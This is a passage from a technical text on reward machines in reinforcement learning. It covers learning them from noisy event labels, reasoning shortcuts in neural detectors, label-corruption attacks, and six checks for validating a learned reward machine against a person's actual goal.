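They tested these on a small gold-mining problem, two grid worlds with camera images, and a simulated robot car, averaging over eight runs. The third method did nearly as well as an agent given the true events. A recurrent network without the reward machine made little progress.

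The other two methods failed in different ways. In one grid world, the agent had to collect a package without running a red light, and its only camera faced forwards. With the naive method, it often reversed through the junction, so it couldn't see the light and recorded no violation. In the other grid world, the agent had to make sure that a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. With independent updating, it often stayed in the hall while its estimated probability that all the chores were already done rose at every step.

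The third method takes more work to set up. For each of the three larger worlds, Li and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true nodes, and they point out that the training data may contain too few examples of rare transitions. All the agents also received the true rewards during training. Both the labels and the rewards require someone to know what really happened, at least until training ends.

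Getting event labels from a general-purpose model takes less effort. In the traffic-light world, GPT-4o, which can interpret images, detected events nearly as well as a network trained for the task. But it can supply labels only for the first two methods, which still treat its errors as unrelated.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Most of the methods described earlier for learning a reward machine from observed rewards treat every label as correct, so one false label can add a node. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, let the learner discount doubtful evidence. Their method has four steps:

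1. Turn each sensor reading into a probability that the event occurred.
2. Draw several possible label sequences from these probabilities for every recorded run.
3. Search for the machine with the lowest score, which adds the length of its rules to a penalty for each sequence whose outcome it gets wrong.
4. Train the agent on that machine, and search again if the probabilities over nodes often disagree with how runs really ended.

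Parać and colleagues tested their method on three office tasks: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, and their detections were correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. The agents often performed as well as agents given hand-written machines, but they did worse at 50% when delivering coffee and mail, and at both 80% and 50% when visiting four places. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, training at 50% did not finish within 24 hours, and the researchers put the practical limit at about 75%.

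The 2026 successor, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replaces the tables of estimates with neural networks and adds the world of coloured balls. With detections correct 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each of five labels is right 80% of the time, only about a third of successful runs have no labelling errors.

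The same study gives a reason not to judge a machine by the agent's score. When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, agents with learned machines scored higher than agents with the correct one. Under the correct machine, small probabilities of false detections added up until the agent believed it had finished, which ended the run early. The learned machine let this belief grow more slowly. It suited the noisy sensors better, but a designer who later installs good sensors has no reason to keep it.

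Penalties can also easily make the learner discard a rare but valid way of doing the task. In another example from the study, an agent may visit either A or B. When the data contain one run of each, a rule for B adds 6 to the total penalty and ignoring the run to B adds only 5, so the learner keeps a machine that rewards only A. More runs to B can make it switch to a machine that rewards only B, and in theory it can alternate between the two forever.

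Both studies assume that the agent knows for certain how each run ended, for example because a human supervisor tells it. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery, but less so for a goal that people judge inconsistently.

### Learning the detectors as well

The designer may have only camera images and no event detectors. In the *neural reward machines* of Umili and colleagues, the designer supplies the machine, and a neural network learns to recognise its events. The network assigns each event a probability from each image. The machine, written as matrices, converts these into probabilities over nodes and then over rewards. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards match the observed ones, so nobody has to label the images. Umili and colleagues report that this outperformed deep learning methods that cannot use the machine.

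However, a network can match the rewards without having learned the right events. In one of their tasks, an agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. A network that swaps the labels for the pickaxe and the lava still predicts every reward correctly. If the designer then reuses its labels for a task where lava is forbidden, the agent will avoid the pickaxe and walk into the lava.

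Umili and colleagues call such a wrong solution a *reasoning shortcut*. They give an algorithm that lists the shortcuts for a given task that remain even when the data contain every possible observation, and it runs about 1,000 times faster than basic methods. The coffee machine does not allow this kind of swap, because a network that mistook requests for deliveries would predict −1 where the robot observes 0. But if everyone in the recordings raises a hand when asking, the network may learn to detect raised hands instead of requests. The algorithm would not list this shortcut, since more varied recordings would remove it.

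*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) builds on the same model. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses it to learn detectors for many temporal-logic tasks, and reports that this eases the difficulty neural reward machines have with rare rewards. Training on several tasks should also remove some shortcuts. For instance, a second task that rewards the pickaxe and forbids lava would contradict the swap.

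### Errors that somebody causes on purpose

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an attacker could also cause them deliberately. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents what its author believes to be the first class of attacks on agents that use reward machines. These agents are generally vulnerable because they depend on their event labels. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, which cites Nodari's 2023 work, wrong labels can make agents skip necessary parts of a task or pursue the wrong goal.

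Average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm deliberate errors can do, because an attacker can choose when they happen. A detector that fails once in 1,000 readings is 99.9% accurate, but that one failure can ruin the run if it comes at the decisive step. Keeping probabilities over nodes helps only if the detector reports low confidence, which a successfully deceived detector won't do. For events with serious consequences, the designer can add a second detector that fails for different reasons, or have the robot ask the person before it acts.

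### Checking the order of events

A designer should test the machine and the detectors separately. The simplest way is to put each test run through the machine twice, first with correct labels entered by hand and then with the detectors' labels. If only the detectors' labels produce the wrong rewards, the detectors are at fault. The six checks below are ordered from those that need only a list of labels to those that take more time.

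The first check is the paired-history test with the order of two events swapped. "Asked, delivered" should earn +1 in total and "delivered, asked" should earn −1. If both earn the same, the machine ignores order. One more delivery brings both totals to 0, so the designer should compare the rewards at each step, not just the totals. Where order should not matter, as with collecting coffee and mail, a difference in reward shows that the machine has learned only one of the acceptable orders. Swapping events cannot show whether two requests call for one cup or two, or whether the machine needs an event that has no label.

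### Building runs by hand

Next, the designer writes runs that the data may not contain, as Early and colleagues did to inspect their networks' memory. These should include unanswered requests, repeated requests and deliveries without a request.

Some of the most useful test runs cannot happen in the current environment. Suppose the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. A method that looks for the smallest reward machine will then reward reaching the office and leave out the coffee, because every run that reaches the office has passed the coffee machine. Giving the recovered reward machine the event "office" alone shows that the coffee is missing, which would matter if another door into the office were opened.

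Hand-built runs reveal only the faults the designer thinks to look for. Software can check a rule on many runs at once. The coffee machine has four possible sets of events per step, which gives 1,364 label sequences of up to five steps, and a program can check in all of them that no delivery earns +1 without an earlier request. But if the designer has misunderstood the person, the rule will be wrong too.

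### Adding long delays

The third check puts a long gap between two events. After a request and 500 steps without events, the coffee machine should still be at $u_1$. A neural network's memory of the request may have faded by then, and a model that reads only the latest steps will have lost it.

With real detectors, the delay also reveals false alarms that are too rare to notice in short runs. A detector that falsely reports a request once in 1,000 steps on average has a 39% chance of doing so within 500 steps. If the robot keeps probabilities over nodes, they should stay the same while it learns nothing new. Checking this would have exposed the agent that waited in the hall for the kitchen to become clean.

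A delay does not show whether the machine should still remember a request. Someone who asked for coffee two hours ago may no longer want it, and only they can say when the request expires.

### Comparing the machines that fit

Several machines may have passed every check so far. The designer can list all those that fit the data, remove copies that differ only in the names of their nodes, and search for label sequences on which the rest give different rewards. A program can compare two machines by running them on the same labels. If they have $m$ and $n$ nodes, they can occupy at most $mn$ pairs of nodes, so if their rewards ever differ, they differ on some sequence of at most $mn$ labels.

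For example, the three traces from which the robot learned the reward machine for coffee delivery did not settle whether a person who asks twice wants a second cup. The search would return "asked, asked, delivered, delivered", and the designer could then ask the person about that sequence. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that all the candidates share, such as a missing label or a limit on nodes that excludes the true machine. And when more than 1,000 machines fit, as in one of the block-stacking tests by Shehab and colleagues, the designer may have to compare only a sample.

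### Changing the environment

The fifth check is to simulate a change in the environment for which the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour, such as adding the screen for cancelling requests. The designer trains one agent on each candidate and watches whether it brings the coffee or cancels the request. This can expose a wrong reward that fits all the recorded behaviour.

Changing the environment also tests the detectors. If the 108-cell grid has one coffee machine instead of two, only 48% of the alarms from the same 99% sensor are correct. A robot that acts whenever an event is more likely than not would stop acting on these alarms only if someone had updated its estimate of how common coffee machines are.

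The simulation covers only the changes that somebody thought of, so even if all the agents behave well in it, the candidates may all fail in an office that nobody simulated.

### Asking the person

Finally, the person whose goal it is watches recordings and says whether each reward is right. They should see what happened, not just the event labels, because the labels may be wrong or incomplete. Of the six checks, only this one can show that the designer misunderstood the goal from the start.

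The designer should start with the runs where candidates disagreed. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, since a fault that affects 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 recordings. The person may also make mistakes, for example by giving too much weight to how a recording ends.

Even a careful reviewer can miss something that happened off camera. A recording of run C shows the robot bringing coffee to somebody who has not asked for it on camera, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the request in the corridor will call the delivery a mistake. The designer should show the recording to the person who made the request and ask whether anything outside it affects how they judge the delivery.
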